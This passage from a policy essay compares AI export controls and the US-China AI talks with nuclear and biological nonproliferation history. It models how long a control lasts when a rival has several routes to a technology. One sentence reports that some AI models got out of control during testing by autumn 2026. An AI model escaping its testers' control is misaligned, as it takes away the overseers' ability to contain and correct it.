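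The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is vaguer still. Neither government has recorded it in a written statement, and the public knows of it through Bessent's remarks to reporters. Press accounts of those remarks differ: AsiaOne's has humans taking part in every military decision that uses AI, while Rediff's covers only "major military actions". A drone that picks its own targets in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Lima statement was narrower, but anyone could read what the two leaders had agreed.

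Four days after Shenzhen, Brookings held a discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were proceeding with the dialogue and the channel, so both were still being developed.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group of countries that cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, the kind of body that Wang Yi had called for on the day of the Evian lunch. Its founding members are mostly poorer countries, and China presents it as a way to help them build up their own AI. By August Pax Silica had 24 members and WAICO had 29, according to AI Central, and only Kazakhstan belonged to both. A country could join both without contradicting itself, since Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with standards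 and training, so the small overlap suggests that governments see joining either one as taking a side.

### Why the record proves so little

The table covers only ten meetings, and too much else changed between them to isolate the effect of framing. The United States, for example, endorsed all four texts before Trump returned to office in January 2025, whether they were about safety or weapons, but did not endorse those from Paris and A Coruña. The change of government explains this at least as well as framing does.

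China's record is similarly hard to interpret. It endorsed neither of the 2024 texts from Seoul, one on civil AI and one on military AI. South Korea is an American ally, and the leaders' declaration at the civil summit included a promise to "promote democratic values". China could just as easily have objected to the host or the wording as to the subject.

The fairest comparison is between two meetings in February 2026, because the governments and the technology were practically the same at both. The A Coruña meeting had a security agenda, and 35 countries endorsed its text, but not the United States or China. The New Delhi meeting had a development agenda and drew 88 endorsers, including both of them. The texts differed in more than their subject, though, since A Coruña's principles for using weapons would constrain an army and New Delhi's library of software tools constrains nobody. If India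 had proposed something that required the United States or China to give up money or power, fewer would surely have endorsed it.

The technology also advanced considerably between Bletchley and Shenzhen. In 2023 the delegates described existing AI systems as "relatively easily controlled". By the autumn of 2026 a model had found thousands of unknown flaws in the world's software, and others had got out of control during testing. Trump and Xi may have agreed to a hotline because they talked about security, or because by then they had more reason to fear AI. They also extended a trade truce at the same meeting, and each had reasons to want friendly press coverage.

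## Why controls on a technology weaken over time

The Evian coalition, Belfield's chip agreement and the Trump administration's policy all depend on keeping AI from someone long enough to make a difference. The summits can't show whether that is possible, but governments have tried to contain earlier technologies, and those efforts tend to fail in similar ways.

A government that controls a technology has to block every route by which a rival could get it, for as long as the control lasts. If the rival succeeds even once, nobody can take the know-how back.

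### How a technology gets out

Export controls cannot prevent independent invention. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish "social secrets", such as what ministers said about their war plans, from "technological secrets", which concern how the physical world works. Their example of a technological secret is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A clever enough person or a good enough AI can work out a technological secret without stealing anything. Pruet and colleagues therefore ask whether secrets will last less time because of AI. They add that a rival could make such a discovery inside a small data centre, unseen by outsiders.

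This is more likely when there are many ways to reach the same result. Inventions that get an early lead, often by accident, tend to keep it, so two countries may end up with different designs. But a rival only needs a design that does the same job, and Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation, thinks people can probably discover nature's small set of universal regularities by many paths.

A rival can reverse engineer a product by buying it and taking it apart. This works well when the product reveals how to make it. An advanced chip doesn't, because a microscope can show its circuits but not the factory's methods. A University of Maryland study, *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), stresses the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down.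 The more tacit knowledge a technology requires, the longer it takes to copy.

Theft and smuggling are quicker ways around controls. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a February 2026 paper for an Indian policy institute, Arindam Goswami describes buyers who use middlemen, shell companies and complicated financing to hide where goods are going. He suspects that official bans encourage industrial spying. However, buyers can't rely on smuggling for a steady supply.

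Skilled people can also carry a technology abroad, as Abiri noted. Goswami notes that China and India both offer scientists abroad money, laboratories and better careers to come home. A government can respond by keeping foreign students and researchers out. Gallagher and colleagues report strong disagreement over whether this would protect anything, and it would certainly deprive universities and companies of talent. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point about Chinese researchers at American AI companies.

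A supplier may also stop complying with the controls. If several countries make the same machine, each loses sales by refusing to export it, and a country that quietly sells gets the business the others turned down. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, which had no legal force. In an essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami recalls that France sold the Soviet Union machines like those that had caused a scandal when Japanese and Norwegian firms sold them, and that it faced minimal consequences. He asks why any other member would then keep complying. Even a single company can undo its own government's control by publishing its model's weights.

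Denying a country a technology can also create a competitor. While the country can buy the best rocket engine or chip abroad, its own manufacturers struggle to find customers. After a ban, they have a protected market and usually a government willing to pay for research. According to Goswami, when China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan developed recycling and alternative materials and reduced its dependence within about five years. He calls the general pattern "strategic reversal". His favourite example is India, which lost access to foreign rocket technology and now sells cheap satellite launches.

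Controls had some success in the Indian case because they caused a long delay. India had to reinvent, at great expense, equipment that it could have bought, and took about two decades to become nearly self-sufficient. The countries that denied it the technology then faced a new competitor.

### When controls last

Controls last longer if the technology depends on a scarce physical input. Gallagher and colleagues explain that hardware often requires a critical material or component with few sources, so governments can monitor its supply. Software has no such input, and they expect attempts to deny access to it will fail. Writing about the American effort to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, Goswami argues that no export control can stop an idea.

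The few countries that supply the input also have to agree. Goswami sorts past controls by how much of the supply chain the controlling countries held and how well they cooperated:

| | Suppliers cooperate | Suppliers do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hold on supply | Nuclear technology: most effective | Supercomputers for India: moderately effective |
| Weak hold on supply | Biotechnology: limited effect | Encryption: least effective |

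He suggests that governments should together hold about 70 per cent of world capacity before they attempt a total ban, though he offers the number only as an illustration.

Agreement is harder when governments haven't decided whom they are trying to stop. Allies can deny a technology to a rival, as CoCom did, or all the suppliers can deny it to everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did together with nuclear exports in the 1970s. Gallagher and colleagues think trying both at once would be counterproductive, because the second approach needs the rival's help. American policy on AI has this problem, since Washington restricts China's access to chips but wants its help against terrorists.

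Controls also depend on someone being able to detect violations. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa's summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, compares nuclear power with AI. If someone starts building a nuclear plant in the United States, their purpose becomes clear fairly early, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Belfield expects heavy electricity use to reveal the largest sites, but it doesn't show what the computers are doing.

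Civilian demand makes a technology harder to control. Companies that expect to sell a product to millions of people pay for its development themselves, resist rules that cost them customers, and have more reason to sell illegally. Uranium enrichment has few civilian uses, while chips have many. Goswami also thinks controls last longer on technologies that change slowly, because governments have to keep rewriting the list of banned goods for those that change quickly.

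People often do not want to control the technologies that can be controlled. Gallagher and colleagues examined five technologies. Quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation could be partly controlled for a limited time, but few people saw a danger clear enough to justify doing so. There was more demand for controls on computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, but it was largely software and had already spread too far to control. They found controls both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and then only to keep the weapons from spreading to more countries, since China and Russia already had advanced programmes.

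Controls weaken partly because of timing. They work best before a technology spreads, when nobody can be sure how dangerous it will be. By the time governments agree that it is dangerous, several companies and countries may already have it.

### The arithmetic of several routes

An example with invented numbers shows how having several routes to a technology shortens the time a rival needs to get it. Suppose the rival could invent the technology, smuggle it, hire the right engineers or find a supplier who defies the controls. Each route would take 36 months on average on its own. The routes are independent, so progress or failure on one doesn't change the odds on the others. Each also has the same chance of succeeding in any month, about one in 36, however long the rival has been trying.

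With four routes open, the monthly chance of escape is about 4 in 36, so the expected time to escape is 36 ÷ 4 = 9 months. The chance that the control survives for *t* months is e^(−4*t*/36), which is about 26 per cent for 12 months.

Suppose the government closes two routes completely by stopping the smugglers and keeping the engineers at home. The expected time until the technology escapes doubles to 36 ÷ 2 = 18 months, and the chance that it stays contained for a year rises to about 51 per cent.

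| Routes left open | Expected escape time | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 months | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 12 months | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 18 months | 51% | 26% |
| 1 | 36 months | 72% | 51% |

Closing one of four routes adds only three months of delay, while closing one of the last two adds eighteen. A government that closes the easy routes but leaves two difficult ones open may therefore do most of the work and get only a small part of the benefit.

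This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all four required the same rare machine, they might all open on the day the rival got it. The expected escape time would then be 36 months, the same as for a single route, and closing two of the routes would not increase it. Denying the rival the machine would block all four, which is why governments look for chokepoints. If the routes only partly depend on the same things, and so tend to open together, the expected time lies between 9 and 36 months.

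The routes may also depend on each other in a way that hurts the government, because a rival that loses two routes can move its money and people to the other two. If that cuts the average time on each remaining route from 36 months to 24, the expected escape time is 12 months instead of 18. If it cuts the average to 18 months, the expected escape time is back to nine months, and closing two routes has gained the government no time.

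The steady monthly chance is another simplification. It suits smuggling, which could succeed in the first week, but a country that wants to build its own version has to get through several stages. Suppose every route has four consecutive stages, each with a steady monthly chance of finishing and an average length of nine months. A route still takes 36 months on average, but the expected escape time with four routes is now about 20 months, and the control has about an 83 per cent chance of lasting a year. A control like this holds well at first and then weakens quickly, so its success in the first year is poor evidence that it will hold in the third.

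Counting a rival's routes around a control is one way to question the estimate, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, that American chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. If the chance of escape is the same every month, even a five-year half-life means that escape takes about seven years on average. If a rival had four independent and equally good routes, each one alone would have to take nearly 30 years on average. Anyone who accepts the estimate has to think that rivals have very few routes, or that the routes depend on the same chokepoint.

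### Stopping a technology and delaying it

Gallagher and colleagues conclude that attempts after the cold war to deny dual-use technology to determined states "slowed but rarely stopped" them, and call denial a "stopgap solution at best". A delay may still be enough for a government that needs only a few years, though not for one that wants to stop its rival for good.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who discuss AI risk tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She is right that this is a mistake, but not every delay is worthwhile. Its value depends on whether the government can finish something useful before the control fails, and on what it gives up for the extra time.

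Suppose the technology in the example above is a model that finds flaws in software, and repairing the most important systems will take six months. The control has a 51 per cent chance of lasting that long with four routes open, and a 72 per cent chance with two. That 21-point gain could justify a lot of lost sales. But if the government needs three years to build chip factories, the chances are only about 2 per cent and 14 per cent, and it should probably look for another plan.

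A delay also helps more if the leader keeps improving its technology. A rival that gets last year's model may still be a year behind, so the leader can stay ahead by building better models than the ones that leak. This doesn't work for a recipe for a deadly pathogen, which is as dangerous ten years later as on the first day. In that case, delay helps only if governments use the time to prepare vaccines and other defences.

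The value of a few months also depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues argue that if its abilities grow gradually as countries spend more on it, the country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's projects, and a short lead won't bring the leader much power. If its abilities jump suddenly, a short lead could be decisive, and the country that is behind has the motive for sabotage that MAIM depends on. Pruet and colleagues observe that a government is calmer when it believes it has time to respond. A control can give the leader's defenders that time but make the rival more frightened. Gaining a few months is therefore both most valuable and most dangerous when AI's abilities jump suddenly.

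The damage from a control may outlast it, because lost customers and allies may not come back and a rival that has built its own industry won't close it when the ban ends. Goswami therefore recommends limiting controls on emerging technologies to five to seven years when the target has strong research of its own, along with incentives to cooperate and regular reviews. He would attempt comprehensive denial only when the benefits are more than twice the costs. He gives little evidence for these numbers, and nobody can measure the benefits that precisely, but with an end date a government would at least have to say what the delay is for.

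### The successes that nobody remembers

Most people know that the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb, but few could name a weapon that no country ever built. If people remember the failures of control and forget its successes, the history will look worse than it was. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes this argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He lists technologies that governments abandoned or never pursued, including radiological "death dust" weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He says people also tend to dismiss such cases afterwards by assuming that the technology would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

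Grace gives examples from civilian life. Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans or alter their genes, although she thinks doing so could give a country a competitive advantage and countries have not explicitly coordinated to prevent it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Some technologies also progress slowly without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

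AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The three it has investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa questions how strong the temptation was, because the world might gain trillions from a cooler climate while the company that paid for the cooling gained very little. AI companies can charge their customers, so they have much more reason to go ahead than a geoengineering company would.

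Restraint on a technology can grow stronger with time, as it did with nuclear power. According to AI Impacts, building costs fell as the number of plants grew, until regulation and public opposition from around 1970 led engineers to build fewer plants and learn less about building them cheaply. An export control on AI doesn't have this effect, because the leading country keeps building and improving the technology while trying to deny it to others.

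In most of these cases, governments, companies or scientists chose not to build something. The cases are good evidence that valuable technologies are not always inevitable, so they help people who want rivals to agree on limits for superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence on whether one country can keep a technology from another that badly wants it. Export controls deal with that situation, since a government has no reason to ban the export of something nobody is trying to buy.

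Maas is cautious about AI even for limits that everyone accepts. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Korzekwa adds that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody. A norm that most developers respected could therefore be a great success by the standards of nuclear power and still not be enough for AI.

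Selection bias also affects the evidence on containment. If GCHQ had discovered something that no outsider ever found, and had never disclosed it, the discovery would not be on any list, so the published cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Goswami's examples may have the same bias, because he relies heavily on India, which had good scientists and enough patience to overcome the controls. Iraq in the 1980s lacked the necessary laboratories and partners. Export controls, intelligence operations and finally military force stopped its nuclear programme. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the size of the bias is unknown. The bias is a reason to expect controls to last somewhat longer than the famous failures suggest, especially against a weak target, but not to expect them to last against a country with China's scientists, money and home market.

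## Nuclear and biological technology: controls backed by treaty

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can contain a technology. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and 81 years later only nine countries have them. But the Soviet Union, the rival Washington most wanted to keep from getting the bomb, had one within about four years. Lasting success came later, with countries that were weaker or had allies to protect them, after the two superpowers had begun to work together.

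### Four years of monopoly

In 1939 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, asked colleagues in other countries to stop publishing their work on splitting the atom. A French team published anyway. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best, though he probably helped prepare the way for later censorship. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews that study along with 42 other works that use nuclear history to advise on AI.

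The wartime bomb project had guards, censors and towns closed to outsiders, but secrets still leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new civilian commission ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. The Act also made almost all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was conceived. Americans could no longer share that information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The law annoyed Britain but did not stop it from starting its own programme within months and testing a weapon in October 1952.

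The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Fuchs's spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two, but they would have built a bomb without him, because they had able physicists and a government willing to make almost any sacrifice for one.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, takes this as a warning against leaving AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving hardly any time for safety work.

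In June 1946, while Congress was debating the secrecy law, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American Baruch Plan to the UN. An international authority would control uranium mines and every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and the plan failed at the UN.

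Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's survey, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that no rival will think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's proposed slowdown, with its tighter export controls, had the same weakness in September 2026. (Stalin already had a bomb project of his own, so he might have turned down a fairer offer too.)

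### Sharing in return for inspection

By 1953 secrecy had failed, and in his Atoms for Peace speech that December President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and to check that nobody diverted material to weapons. The United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to other countries, including one to Iran in 1967. In return it got promises of peaceful use and inspections, but it also spread the skills that a weapons programme would need.

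The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members gave up the right to have nuclear weapons and agreed to let IAEA inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, these members could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice.

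Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could act on their shared wish to stop nuclear weapons from spreading only because each could by then destroy the other. They see no comparable understanding between the leading AI powers yet.

The treaty also started with large gaps. China and France did not join until 1992. According to many published accounts, China helped Pakistan with its nuclear weapons in the 1980s, when the treaty did not yet bind China.

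### India's test and Khan's customers

India never joined the treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. Goswami recounts that India used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water from the United States, both meant for peaceful use. The main supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for nuclear exports. Goswami points out that the group formed only after the failure it was meant to prevent. The group made an exception for India in 2008, when the United States wanted civilian nuclear trade with India, which it had come to see as a partner.

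The suppliers' rules applied to governments, but the next leak came through private business. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm with access to secret designs for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs home, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Meanwhile, Khan and a network of middlemen and small manufacturers in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

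Western intelligence agencies infiltrated Khan's network and intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. The existing treaties bound states but barely covered private sellers like Khan, so in April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which ministers later cited at the Seoul AI summit.

### Kennedy's forecast

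In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 had them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries, with about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. One other country, South Africa, built bombs and then dismantled them.

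| Country | First test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear power |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Recognised nuclear power |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised nuclear power |
| France | 1960 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged, probably armed by the late 1960s | Never joined |
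| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | None, built six bombs by 1989 | Joined in 1991 after dismantling them |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

Six of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons probably had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Only four have built them in the 56 years since, and North Korea is the only one that did so after joining the treaty. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear programmes as members, but neither built a weapon.

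But the difference between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments did nothing, and he had a reason to describe the worst case because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Some of the countries he had in mind might never have wanted a bomb.

### Materials or motives

One explanation for the small number of nuclear-armed states is control of materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined, and making them takes specialised plants that suppliers can refuse to equip and that inspectors and spies can look for. If this is the main reason, the limited spread of nuclear weapons is a success for export controls.

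The other reason so few countries have nuclear weapons is that most of those able to build them decided against it. West Germany and Japan had the money and the engineers, but the United States had promised to protect them. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programmes and in 1991 agreed to inspect each other. Pakistan and North Korea were far poorer than any of these but wanted the bomb badly enough to get it, so wealth and technical skill alone are a poor guide to which countries have nuclear weapons.

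R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, has made the strongest case for this second view. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help and without materials that export controls could stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had got centrifuges with very modest staff and technical resources, and access to the technology had stopped being a real constraint by the 1970s and 1980s. The machine hadn't changed, but the countries had become better at engineering.

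Kemp also found that today's controls would not have stopped those earlier programmes, MIT News reported. He therefore wants governments to focus more on the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as their alliances and the norms they live under, and less on keeping technology from them.

Kemp's cases include only countries that tried, which are probably better equipped than those that didn't. Building a few centrifuges is also much easier than running a secret plant large enough to arm a country. Libya had Khan's designs, much of his equipment and plenty of oil money, but after years of effort it still had no working enrichment plant. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praises the article but doubts that it will settle a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

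South Korea shows how the two explanations fit together. In the 1970s it wanted to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale, and could press Seoul hard because South Korea depended on American troops. Control of the equipment gave Washington warning and time to act, and the alliance let it make both threats and offers. Without the alliance, South Korea would probably have looked for another route, as Pakistan did when France cancelled a similar sale.

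A country is more willing to go without a bomb if inspections show that its neighbours are doing the same. But until 1991 inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments declared, and Iraq passed its inspections while hiding a large nuclear programme. The IAEA then drew up an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. Inspectors of data centres would face the same problem with undeclared sites.

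Guarantees can fail too. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### The treaty in 2026

Almost every country still belongs to the NPT, but its members are finding it harder to agree. They hold a conference every few years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 diplomats from 130 states failed to adopt an eight-page text after four weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

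The main obstacle to agreement at the 11th NPT Review Conference was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked agreement at the 2022 conference over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian power plant, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a plan for talks on banning nuclear weapons from the Middle East. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences can't ignore regional quarrels but should not focus on them.

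That is close to what Komaitis said about security at the UN's AI talks, and it suggests that a large meeting will struggle whenever an ongoing conflict between its members gets into the text. But the failures have done less damage than they would to an AI summit, which has only its document. The members' treaty duties and the inspections continue whether or not they agree on a new document.

Iran is now the hardest test of the inspection system. The IAEA's board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia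 and China voted against, and each can veto any action by the Council.

Before the attacks, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons if enriched further, by the IAEA's yardstick. The agency doesn't know how much of it survived. In November, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told its board that his country would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" and being asked for details of its sites on the other, Mehr News reported in *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*.

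In Iran, the bombing damaged the nuclear plants and ended the inspections. The strikes probably delayed any Iranian bomb, but the governments that ordered them now know less about Iran's nuclear material than before. This matters for the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, because the more stable versions of that plan need inspections as well as threats.

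They may also have made Iran want a bomb more. In October a hardline party called for Iran to leave the treaty, arguing that recent wars had shown it needed nuclear weapons for deterrence (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). The foreign minister said on 1 November that Iran was still a member and kept its commitments. Three weeks later the head of the parliament's security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided on it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

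### Biology: rules without inspectors

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss a new technique for moving genes between organisms. The year before, some of them had called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. The participants agreed to match laboratory precautions to the likely danger of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US government turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed the rules over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

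Biologists call such precautions "containment", meaning that organisms are kept inside a laboratory. Nobody at Asilomar tried to keep the technique from other countries. The pause held because the field was small, most of its researchers lived on public grants, and hardly anyone had a product to sell yet. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to slow down for safety, but it is very little evidence of whether rivals can.

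Governments dealt with the weapons separately. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile such weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined at the start, but the convention made no provision for inspectors.

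The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. The West learned how big the programme was only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

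Diplomats then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheater, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. They also argued that inspections would expose secrets of drug companies and defensive research. Vaynman and Volpe make nearly the same argument about AI.

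Even so, no government today openly defends having biological weapons, probably in part because of the convention. Terrorists have almost never used them successfully, but that has more to do with how hard they are to make and use. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. If AI systems can supply the skills the cult lacked, the convention will have to prevent attacks that technical difficulty has mostly prevented so far.

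Biology resembles AI more closely than nuclear power does, because most of the work is civilian and there is no rare material to guard. The Soviet case is therefore an awkward precedent for Trump and Xi's Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which also has no inspectors.

### What carries over to AI

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and many others have suggested an IAEA for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They give three reasons.

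AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters most to relations between states as a weapon. AI is useful in nearly every industry, and most of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, aren't weapons. A ban on AI would therefore be harder for a country to accept than a ban on nuclear weapons, because it would mean giving up benefits such as a better health service and cheaper software.

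Horowitz and Kahn's second reason is that AI has no *excludable input*, an essential resource that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel for uranium and plutonium, and a cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

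Third, Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's military position, so what matters most is whether a country has the bomb at all. AI is more like engines or electricity, where a better version brings a somewhat bigger advantage, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. They allow that superintelligence might create one, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

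They would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies everybody already has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

I would rank the excludable input last of the three, because Kemp's work on nuclear technology weakens the case for it. If nearly any country can build a centrifuge, enriched uranium isn't very excludable either, and the treaty has lasted mainly because most countries preferred a world with few bombs.

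If so, the more serious difference is that countries can prosper without nuclear weapons, but few governments think the same is true of AI.

### Chips as the scarce input

Those who compare advanced chips to uranium have a good answer to part of this. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, gives it in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Five companies, all in the United States or allied countries, make the great majority of the equipment for advanced chip factories, and nobody can yet build such a factory without American technology. Because each new generation of frontier models takes more computing power, a country short of chips falls further behind over time.

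On this view, Horowitz and Kahn are wrong to treat smuggling as proof that chips can't be controlled. Nuclear smuggling happened too, and chip controls should be judged by whether a rival can get enough chips to compete.

Hatz reports two limits that even supporters of this approach accept. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than nuclear material. Publishing a model's weights, which gives the finished product to people who could never have made it, also has no nuclear equivalent. McGuire himself raises a third limit, which Belfield also accepted. As algorithms improve, a small model on an ordinary computer might one day do what worries governments now, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink in the same way. Controlling chips could therefore help a country stay ahead at the frontier for some time, but do little to keep older abilities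 that are still dangerous from terrorists.

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is useful even where it doesn't fit. Researchers borrow vocabulary from nuclear policy, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with deterrence, and learn from its failures, such as the Baruch Plan. And because serious people once proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear work, it is easier to discuss equally bold ideas about AI. These are fair points, but she left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or without making recommendations for AI. That probably removed some of the sceptics, so it is not surprising that most of the remaining authors found the comparison worthwhile.

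Gallagher and colleagues doubt that a government can deny technology to a rival while enlisting its help against others, but the United States did both with the Soviet Union. This was possible because the two policies covered different technologies. By 1968 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for nearly twenty years, and Washington was not trying to take it away. With AI, both policies concern the same technology.

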